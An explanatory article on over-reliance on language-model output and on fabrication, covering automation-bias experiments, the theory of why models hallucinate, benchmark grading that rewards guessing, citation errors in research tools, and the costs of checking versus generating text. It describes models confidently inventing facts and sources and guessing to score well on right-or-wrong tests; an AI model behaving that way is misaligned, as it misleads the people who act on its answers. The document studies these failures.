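# Over-reliance on generated text, and fabrication that outpaces checking

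## What over-reliance on generated text means

Over-reliance on generated text means acting on text from a language model when it is wrong, or letting the model make a decision it should not make. A language model is a program that writes text in response to requests, such as the one behind ChatGPT. In an invented example, an official at a transport ministry has to sign a ninety-page report on the country's road bridges by Friday. A colleague has used a language model to write the two-page summary and the sixty footnotes. The summary lists 140 bridges as urgently needing repair, but the engineers' chapter lists 410. The summary also omits the engineers' warning that inspectors never reached a third of the bridges, and two of the footnotes cite studies that do not exist. The official reads the summary, finds it clear, glances at the footnotes and signs, and the ministry then budgets for 140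 repairs.

Nobody in this story lied. Most of the summary is accurate and fifty-eight of the footnotes are correct, which is partly why nobody checked more closely. Psychologists and engineers were studying the same kind of mistake in cockpits and control rooms long before programs could write reports.

### How generated text differs from other machine output

A language model builds its answer a word or part of a word at a time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with GPT-4 in March 2023, describes the usual two stages of training. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a large body of internet text, then adjusts it towards answers that human raters prefer. Many systems also search the web or run calculations before they answer, but the model still composes the sentences.

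A calculator practically always gives the one right answer to a sum, so the user only needs to check that they pressed the right keys. A search engine mostly points to pages that other people wrote, which may be false, but the reader can see who published them. A language model's answer is new text with no single correct version to compare it with, and its false sentences can read as smoothly as its true ones. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, add that such output is often partly right, so a reader may accept the general direction of an answer, doubt one of its facts and copy a third element without noticing it. They also point to the range of tasks. The same program drafts code, summarises engineering reports and gives marriage advice, and good performance on one of these tasks is weak evidence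 about the others.

A fabrication is a false statement, source or quotation that a model presents as fact, whether or not anybody intended it. The common word is "hallucination", which OpenAI used in the system card while acknowledging that it may suggest a human-like mind. OpenAI distinguished two kinds. In a closed-domain case, the user gives the model a text to work from and the model adds something the text does not contain. The figure of 140 bridges is an example, and anyone can catch it by checking the report. In an open-domain case, the model makes a false claim about the world, as with the two nonexistent studies, and readers have to search outside the document to catch it.

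### Reliance, trust and the two ways to go wrong

Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. In this account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, an official may have a low opinion of language models but still sign a generated document because time is short. A survey of how far people trust AI is therefore poor evidence of what they will act on.

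Some sources don't separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an act. OpenAI's system card, for example, defined over-reliance as users trusting and depending on the model too much. A behavioural definition, which Ibrahim and colleagues also adopt, is easier to test because researchers can check whether someone accepted a wrong figure.

Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of a machine that would have helped "disuse". They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, because people stop attending to an alarm after enough of them. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted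 off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Disuse rarely makes the news, because a report that took three weeks longer than necessary looks like any other report. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, "abuse", for when managers and designers automate a job without regard to what remains for the human operator, which encourages both misuse and disuse.

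This definition counts any acceptance of a wrong output as over-reliance, so a person who sensibly follows a very good adviser will still over-rely now and then. Some of these errors are worth tolerating, if the checking needed to catch them would be a greater burden than the errors themselves. For tasks with no agreed right answer, such as career advice, Ibrahim and colleagues propose to call it over-reliance when someone relied on the model and did not get the result they wanted. That makes the term usable for more tasks, but it also counts people who were merely unlucky as having judged badly.

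Alberdi et al. (2009), whose case study concerned computer support in health care, objected to the term "over-reliance". They argued that it suggests a known cause and so invites the usual remedies of more training and new procedures, which do not address every cause. The objection is fair, but using the term only to describe behaviour answers most of it, because that leaves open why people behave that way.

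One proposed cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experimental studies, describes two kinds of error it causes. An error of commission is doing something wrong because the machine advised it. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alert. The official makes the first error by budgeting for 140 bridges, and the second by never thinking about the uninspected third of the network because the summary does not mention it. Omissions are probably harder to notice in generated text, since there is nothing on the page to question.

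### An early experiment

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her collaborator Kathleen Mosier measured both errors in the 1990s. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on their programme, describes an experiment with 80 students at a simple flight simulator. Each student flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Across the flights, 100 events required a button press. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always correct. The aid gave no prompt on six events, and on another six it gave a prompt that the instruments contradicted.

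The students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while those with it missed 2.44. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six false prompts. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none. Aviation Today (2000), covering the version that Skitka, Mosier and their colleague Mark Burdick published in 1999, gave the same results as percentages. Aided students missed 41% of the events, compared with 3% for unaided students, and followed 65% of the false prompts.

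The magazine's account left out that the aided students scored higher overall. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students. The aid gained its users about 11.2 correct responses on the 88 events where it was right. They lost about 2.3 on the events it missed and 3.9 on those it got wrong, for a net gain of about 5. A student who only followed the aid would have scored 88, roughly the same as the aided group and better than the unaided one. The aided students could have scored higher still by glancing at gauges they knew to be accurate.

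The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it had announced 94% of events. Those who made more errors of both kinds tended to agree that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map.

In a follow-up in the same report, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 crews of two, in which the second member helped monitor the instruments while also working through multiplication problems. The second person made no measurable difference to the number of false prompts followed or to omissions, which bears on the common assumption that a second signature makes a document safe. Adding the word "Verify" to each prompt or telling crews that they must verify every one made no measurable difference either. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of false prompts followed from 3.84 out of six under ordinary training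 to 2.59, but did not reduce omissions.

Students working for course credit are not airline crews, and a real cockpit aid that failed this often would not stay in service, but professional pilots were no more careful. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning display showed a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down an engine because of the message, then stated in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire. Lee and See's account allows for this kind of difference between people's stated views and their behaviour.

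The gauges are a bigger obstacle to applying these results to generated text. Skitka's students could check by glancing at an instrument they knew to be right, so the experiment shows what people do when checking takes almost no effort. The ministry official has no such instrument for the footnotes and would have to search libraries and databases.

### From cockpits to text

The first worries about language models were about people using them to deceive. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), but withheld the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation and spam among the feared uses, and warned that such technologies were lowering the cost of fake content. The World Economic Forum (2019) described one sample, a nine-paragraph news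 story about the discovery of four-horned unicorns, with invented quotations from invented scientists. Kahn (2019), in *This Article Is Fake News. But It’s Also The Work of AI*, contrasted this with the 2016 American election, when people still had to write Russia's fake stories.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) found minimal evidence of misuse by the end of that period. People on public forums had discussed misusing the model, but the researchers saw no sign that anyone was building the tools to do so. They could not see what states or organised criminals were doing, and they noted that GPT-2 still needed substantial human supervision to produce convincing messages consistently. They thought an easy public interface could change this. Chatbots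 provided one from 2022, so the 2019 findings are weak evidence about the misuse of later models.

The concern with honest users appeared in between, when *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, listed over-reliance as a key risk because the model's suggestions could look correct without doing what the programmer wanted. In one example, Codex was asked to add 3 to one number, subtract 4 from two others and return the product of all four. It did the addition and one of the subtractions, then multiplied only two of the numbers. The resulting program runs without errors but returns a wrong answer. The paper also cautioned that automation bias might become harder to guard against as models improved. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a Microsoft review of about 60 papers, observed that calls for human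 oversight make users the last line of defence against AI failures, a role that over-reliance undermines.

In the best-known version of this argument, OpenAI's GPT-4 system card says that over-reliance probably increases with a model's capability and reach, because mistakes become harder to spot and general trust grows. Fabrications could become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, since users who find it accurate on familiar subjects will believe it on unfamiliar ones. OpenAI also suspected that cautious wording might increase over-reliance, because users would come to trust the model's caution.

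This is reasoning more than measurement, and it is incomplete without growth in use. The same card reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding open-domain fabrications. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 10 answers out of 100 wrong and its users catch half, so 5 errors get through. If a better model gets 2 wrong and its users catch neither, only 2 get through. With ten times as many answers, 20 would. OpenAI's claim therefore depends heavily on "reach", and more than a billion people now use AI.

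Ibrahim and colleagues respond to the objection that documented harms are isolated cases by saying that researchers still lack good ways to measure reliance on open-ended text. This explains why the evidence was thin in 2025, but it doesn't show that the harms are widespread. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the official *International AI Safety Report 2026* has since repeated the warning about over-reliance. It cites a study in which clinicians detected tumours during colonoscopy at a 6% lower rate after several months of working with AI assistance. If that pattern is general, reliance also weakens the skill that checking requires.

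People often merge two claims that run through this history. The first is that people and organisations accept output they should have checked. Skitka's students did so with the correct answer in front of them, but the claim would be much weaker if people using language models mostly accepted correct output, or if the errors they let through did too little harm to justify the checking. The second is that people with language models can produce falsehoods faster than anyone can check them. This depends on the cost ratio, which is the cost of checking an item divided by the cost of generating it, and it could be true even if every checker were diligent. If an official traced all sixty footnotes and found the two false ones, the first claim would not apply, but the second might if forty such reports arrived every week.

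## How models produce false statements that read well

Suppose that one of the two false footnotes in the ministry's report cites "Marsh and Okonkwo (2014), 'Inspection intervals for ageing road bridges', *Journal of Structural Upkeep*", and that neither the article nor the journal exists. The model wrote this footnote the same way it wrote the fifty-eight correct ones. It used the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picked one of the more likely tokens, added it to the text and repeated.

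When a model generates a footnote without looking up the article, the most likely first token is part of a surname, because so many footnotes in the training text begin with one. A year, a title, a journal and page numbers follow in their usual order. The model has seen this format so often that it rarely gets it wrong. But each pairing of surnames with a title is a separate fact. Where training left no strong link between them, the probability is spread over many plausible names, and the model picks one anyway. Later tokens have to fit the earlier ones, so the invented details agree with each other.

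For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. The real dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. All three invented titles sound like something a researcher in that field might have written.

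### Why accurate training text would not be enough

Training text contains many falsehoods, and models repeat some of them. But Kalai and his co-authors, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that a model would make errors even if every sentence it trained on were true. They compare writing a valid statement with the apparently easier job of judging whether a statement is valid.

They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half its items are true statements from the training text, and half are falsehoods drawn at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can sit this test. The examiner looks up the probability that the model gives to each statement, and counts the statement as "valid" if that probability is above a cut-off of 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

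error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid statements ÷ number of falsehoods) − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between how often the model writes statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training text. The first stage of training pushes δ towards zero, because a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions whenever there is a gap.

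The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a judge can make. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model must write that statement with a probability above the cut-off. False statements make up half of the test, so each one appears there at half the cut-off rate, which gives the factor of 2. If the judge rejects a true statement, the model has given it too little probability. A calibrated model must put the missing probability on other statements below the cut-off, and nearly all of those are false.

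Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. A model with no information about someone's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is right about the false half of the test and wrong about the true half, an error rate of 50%. The formula then gives a bound of 2 × 50% − 1/364, or about 99.7%, on the writing error, which matches how often a date picked at random is wrong. Spelling follows patterns, so the judge rarely errs and the bound is close to zero. The footnote about Marsh and Okonkwo can therefore be entirely false without containing a spelling mistake.

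An earlier paper, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), estimated how many facts are like the unknown birthday, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher can estimate the chance that the next bird will be a new species by taking the share of sightings so far that were of species seen only once. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about a fifth of further birthday statements from the same kind of text would concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A calibrated model should get at least about that share wrong. The 2025 paper extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

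This result is the best-known part of the theory, but it fits the running example badly. Authors publicise their articles, so a real article tends to appear in many places, such as its author's web page, databases and other articles' references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that few references should therefore appear only once, even though invented references have been a prominent kind of fabrication. They suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but they don't test it for references.

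Another case gives better evidence that how a model stores text matters. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly.

Defining a fact is also a problem. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a statement is a fact only if it is in the model's training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote something true that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 proof avoids this by dividing statements into valid and false ones from the start, but it has to assume that somebody can tell which are which.

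Fabrication is still avoidable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answered from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never fabricate. It would also be badly calibrated, meaning that its output would look nothing like ordinary text. The second stage of training could move a model toward answering this way, and to some extent it does.

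### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep producing false statements after training because developers choose between models by test scores, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining. Of ten popular tests examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

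They propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 60% likely to be right should then abstain, since it would expect to gain 0.6 and lose 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. At 90% it should answer, for an expected gain of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Ordinary grading is the case t = 0, where the penalty disappears and any answer with some chance of being right beats silence.

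The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three columns below are OpenAI's percentages, and the other three are scores calculated from them using different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
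|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. With either penalty, it scores far lower than the other model, and a program that abstained on every question would beat both. Neither model was told about a penalty, so the last two columns are a little unfair to them.

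The *Nature* version tested what happens when the question states the penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple remedy: the model answers twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced right ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who went by accuracy would have rejected the remedy. With one point off for each error, however, the remedy raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating that penalty in the question, without the remedy, raised the score to 0.18, so the model adjusted to the penalty, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy.

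The experiment is good evidence that accuracy scores penalize a useful remedy. It can't show how much of today's fabrication comes from developers trying to raise those scores. Developers can evidently reduce fabrication without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 4 percentage points more of the questions correctly.

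Scoreboards have also begun to change. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's headline index now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on a knowledge test and 5% to avoiding wrong guesses on it. Under those weights, a model that gets half the questions right and a quarter wrong benefits on average from an extra guess only if that guess has more than a two-in-three chance of being right.

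### How often current models guess wrong

The knowledge test in that index is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which measures how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In November 2026 the firm reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

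The rate in these figures is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which includes partial answers and abstentions, so Astra's 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, right answers minus wrong ones, and readers can use the two figures to calculate what share of all questions each model got right and wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, with a net score of 48, must have answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Claude therefore answered more questions correctly, but roughly a fifth of the answers it gave were false, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. Someone who will check every answer anyway might reasonably prefer Claude, but the ministry official, who checks almost nothing, would be safer with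 Carbon.

When the error rate is the share of wrong answers among questions a model didn't answer correctly, it can rise even as models improve. Suppose one model answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly and gets 20 wrong, and a better one answers 80 correctly and gets 12 wrong. The rate rises from 40% (20 of 50) to 60% (12 of 20), although the number of false answers has fallen.

Changes to the test also make rates hard to compare over time. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 92% and GPT-6 Astra's was 51%, both on the older version. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% therefore does not show that the newer model is worse.

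### What search fixes and what it leaves

Some products search for web pages or documents before they answer, add passages from them to the model's input, and link to the sources in the answer. This helps most with rare facts. The model may have learned almost nothing in training about a birthday that appeared in one obituary, but if the search finds the obituary, the model only has to copy the date. In the footnote's case, a search would probably find a real article on bridge inspection to cite.

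When a search finds nothing useful, the model still has an incentive to guess, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Search doesn't fix miscounting either. It also allows a less obvious error, in which the source exists but does not support the claim. For example, a model might find a real survey reporting that many road authorities inspect their bridges late, and cite it for the claim that late inspection causes most collapses. A reader who follows the link finds a real article on the right subject and may well stop checking. Legal research tools make this error too.

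*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citing a real source that does not support the claim from the older problem of citing a source that does not exist. The paper studies whether cited web addresses are real, and finds high-stakes fields the most vulnerable. It also collects results on unsupported claims from tests of "deep research" tools, which run many searches and write a long report. In 2025, Du and colleagues gave such tools 100 doctoral-level research tasks and checked whether each cited page supported its claim. The share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. A report with sixty footnotes would therefore contain about 13 unsupported claims at the lower rate and 3 or 4 at the higher. Developers have since replaced the models behind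 those products, so current tools may do better.

They did worse on DRACO, a 2026 test of 100 tasks based on what people had asked Perplexity, an AI search service. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, the two weakest areas measured. DRACO grades whole reports against a list of criteria, so the 65% is not the share of citations that were correct and does not contradict the 94%.

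In a research tool, the model that writes the final report may not be the one that read the sources. One model can search, a second condense the results, and a third write the report from those notes. If the second turns "many authorities inspect late" into "late inspection causes collapses", the third can copy the notes perfectly and still cite a real source for a false claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tries to locate the step at which a research tool's unsupported statements and wrong citations arise.

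## What it costs to write a claim and to check it

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He had been reading the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and had just watched the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi argue with a journalist on television. The remark, now known as Brandolini's law, became popular after a photograph of him presenting it at a conference in May 2014 appeared on Twitter, according to *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog.

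Brandolini didn't measure his order of magnitude, or factor of ten, and the actual factor varies enormously from case to case. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a video about COVID-19 that a pineapple importer had made in 15 minutes. If those were eight-hour days, the factor was close to 100. By contrast, the claim that Lisbon is the capital of Spain takes about as long to look up as to type. The law also doesn't distinguish between checking a claim and persuading others of the result. The ministry official only has to find out whether a footnote is true, whereas Yates also had to interview experts and write an article that would persuade the public.

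Corrections also don't always lag behind falsehoods. *The Role of the Crowd in Countering Misinformation* (2020) counted tweets about the supposed link between COVID-19 and 5G phone networks, and found no significant difference between the numbers spreading and countering falsehoods. Ordinary users wrote most of the corrections without linking to a professional fact-check. This is only weak evidence against Brandolini's law, because a tweet that calls a claim false takes as little effort to write as the tweet that made the claim, and may convince nobody.

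### The price of an article and the price of a check

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the costs of writing and checking misinformation generated by language models. It uses 60 topics from recent news in six fields, including health, politics and finance. On each topic, seven models had to invent a false article and rewrite a true one so that it misled, using seven methods for each task. The total of 5,880 articles includes some that a model refused to write or garbled, which the cost figures exclude.

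A language model, GPT-5.2, rated the articles from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

- checkability: how many specific claims the article makes that someone could test
- harm significance: how much damage could follow if people believed it
- source credibility: how authoritative its sources look
- imposter legitimacy: how well it passes for real journalism
- verification cost: how much work it would take to check

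These ratings describe how an article looks to an editor deciding what to check first. To calibrate them, two people scored 100 articles by hand. The researchers used half the articles to adjust GPT-5.2's instructions and half to test the result. Agreement between GPT-5.2's ratings and the human scores was acceptable by the usual standards of such research. How authoritative an article's sources looked was only weakly related to whether its claims held up.

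To compare the costs, Huang and colleagues had an AI agent, a language model that can carry out a series of steps by itself, check the articles by searching the web for evidence. An average article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about twelve times as much. The last column below is calculated from their figures and excludes web search fees.

| Model that wrote the article | Writing (cents) | Checking (cents) | Cost ratio | Ratio without search fees |
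|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 | 57 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 15.7 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 15.0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

The ratio of checking cost to writing cost ranges from 3.6 to 169, mostly because the models' prices differ. Writing costs vary by a factor of more than 30, while checking costs stay between about 15 and 22 cents. Grok's ratio is about 47 times Gemini's mostly because its articles cost much less to write. Search fees make up about two-thirds of the checking cost, at an assumed 2.5 cents per search, so the ratio would be much lower for a checker who pays less for searches.

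Other omissions make the ratio look too low. Huang and colleagues did not measure human time. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, a person who spends ten minutes checking an article costs $5, or about 345 times the average cost of writing it. The 17.86 cents also covers checks that may be inconclusive, since an agent limited to public web pages cannot settle a claim that requires an expert or confidential data. And every article in the test was meant to mislead, whereas an editor has to check true ones too. If one article in ten were false and the agent caught every one, finding a false article would cost about $1.79. However, one check can settle a claim that appears in a thousand copies, which lowers the cost per copy.

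The invented articles tended to attach invented people to real organisations. Depending on the model, 52% to 90% of the institutions they named exist, including the Federal Reserve, but only 5% to 36% of the people and at most 24% of the publications do. Many of the made-up phone numbers began with the Washington area code. A reader who looks up the institution will find it and may stop there. To expose the article, the reader has to establish that the quoted expert does not exist, and a failed search is weak evidence of that because many real officials have no web page. The footnote by Marsh and Okonkwo is hard to check for the same reason.

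Rewritten articles are also hard to check, because they keep much of the true report they started from. With some generation methods, the agent found support for more than three-quarters of their claims. A checker who samples a few sentences could easily miss the distorted ones.

### How many falsehoods get through

The number of falsehoods that get through also depends on checking capacity, which is the number of items that the available people and tools can examine properly in a given time. Suppose that N items arrive, that a share f of them are false, and that staff pick C of them at random to check, where C is at most N. The staff catch a share d of the false items they examine. On average they examine fC false items and catch dfC of them, so

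undetected falsehoods = fN − dfC = f(N − dC)

Suppose the ministry receives 100 briefings a month, one in ten contains a serious false statement, and staff check 50 of them with a 90% chance of spotting a false one. Then 0.1 × (100 − 45) = 5.5 false briefings get through. If language models triple the number of briefings to 300 and staff work harder and check 75, then 0.1 × (300 − 67.5) = 23.25 false briefings get through, more than four times as many.

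Halving the share of false briefings from 10% to 5% would still leave about 11.6 undetected. To get back to 5.5, the share would have to fall to about 2.4%, or staff would have to check 272 of the 300 briefings with the share still at 10%. Checking more carefully would hardly help. Even if staff caught every false briefing they opened, 22.5 would remain among the 225 they never open.

These figures may make the change look worse than it is. The share of all briefings that are false and undetected rises from 5.5% to 7.75%, so the risk to someone who reads a single briefing is only slightly higher. Most of the increase comes from there being more briefings, and the ministry also receives 270 sound ones instead of 90. The formula includes the harm from undetected false briefings but not any value the sound ones have.

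Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, calculated how much a reviewer of financial paperwork would have to read to leave no more than 1% of the answers wrong. The reviewer had to read every answer if the tool gave only answers, but could start with the least confident and stop after 49% if the tool also cited a source and stated its confidence for each one. That kept errors within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. In summaries of real company filings, however, stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

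Targeted checks can do worse than random ones when several AI workers make the same mistake. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a system in which several workers vote on each answer and a checker examines about a quarter of the results. When a shared failure misled 80% of the workers, checking the closest votes left 7.9% of answers wrong, compared with 9.1% for random checks. When it misled 90% of them, checking the closest votes left 10.0% wrong, compared with 9.4% for random checks. Nearly a quarter of the unanimous answers were wrong in that case, and checking only close votes missed them.

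### When a check is worth its cost

Let L be the loss from a false item that gets through and c the cost of checking one item. Without a check, the expected loss is f × L. With a check it is f × (1 − d) × L, plus c. The check therefore pays when

f × d × L > c

Suppose that checking a footnote takes $20 of staff time, that a false footnote costs the ministry $1,000 on average, and that a check catches 90% of false ones. If 10% of footnotes are false, each check saves $90 on average, well above its $20 cost. Checking breaks even when about 2.2% of footnotes are false, so if a better model brings the share down to 2%, each check saves only $18 and the ministry should stop checking.

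Over 10,000 footnotes, the old model produced 1,000 false ones, and the ministry's checks missed 100 of them. The new model produces 200, and all of them get through because the ministry no longer checks. Undetected falsehoods have doubled, yet on paper the ministry is $100,000 better off, since it used to spend $200,000 on checks and lose $100,000 to errors, and now it loses $200,000 to errors alone.

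The calculation is weak because an average loss of $1,000 can hide large differences between footnotes. Perhaps 9,900 of them do no harm if false, while each of the other 100 supports a spending decision and would cost $100,000 if false. The average is still $1,000, so checking every footnote still doesn't pay. But about two of the important ones will be false, and they account for the whole $200,000 of losses. Checking only those 100 would cost $2,000 and prevent about $180,000 of losses. A falling error rate therefore justifies checking fewer items, but not giving up checking altogether, provided that someone can tell in advance which items matter.

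*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes the cost of redoing the task when a check finds a mistake. If repairing a footnote costs $100, catching a false one saves $900 instead of $1,000, so the share of footnotes that must be false for checking to break even rises to about 2.5%.

People can also choose how long to check, which changes the result. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one. Repairing it takes ten minutes, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is worthwhile only when more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, a worker who knows the error rate checks for about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are wrong and for less than one minute when 1% are. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished work contains an error. A model that makes fewer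 errors therefore saves the worker time but doesn't improve the finished work, until its error rate drops below 0.85% and the worker stops checking.

In practice, nobody tells the worker the error rate. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. A worker who believes the rate is 1% when it is actually 10% saves about 12 minutes per task at first, but the extra errors turn that into a loss of 33.5 minutes.

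Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer and has no new data on people. The reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common, but it switched between checking almost nothing and almost everything, while the model predicts a gradual change. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer let a wrong figure into 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

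### Catalini, Hui and Wu's theory

So far the ministry has borne its own losses. A consultancy that writes footnotes for a client may bear only a fifth of the $1,000. Even if 10% of its footnotes are false, a $20 check then saves it $18, so it skips checks that would be worth making for the consultancy and client together. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper from February, build a theory of the whole economy around this kind of problem. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can act with broad autonomy across many tasks.) They compare two costs for every task:

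cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × accumulated knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until an error would show ÷ expert's experience

A programming error may show up within milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years to become apparent, and the expert who approved it remains responsible throughout. Firms automate a task when that costs less than paying a person to do it. They can afford to verify the work when verification costs less than they are willing to pay for it.

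The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheap enough to automate minus the share that are cheap enough to verify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people can afford to verify 50% of tasks, and growth in computing power raises the share cheap enough to automate from 40% to 80%. The gap rises from −10 to +30 percentage points. Catalini and colleagues point out that a negative gap does not guarantee safety, because the tasks that are cheap enough to automate may not be the ones that are cheap enough to verify. If only 30% of tasks are both at the start, firms are already automating another 10% that they cannot afford to verify.

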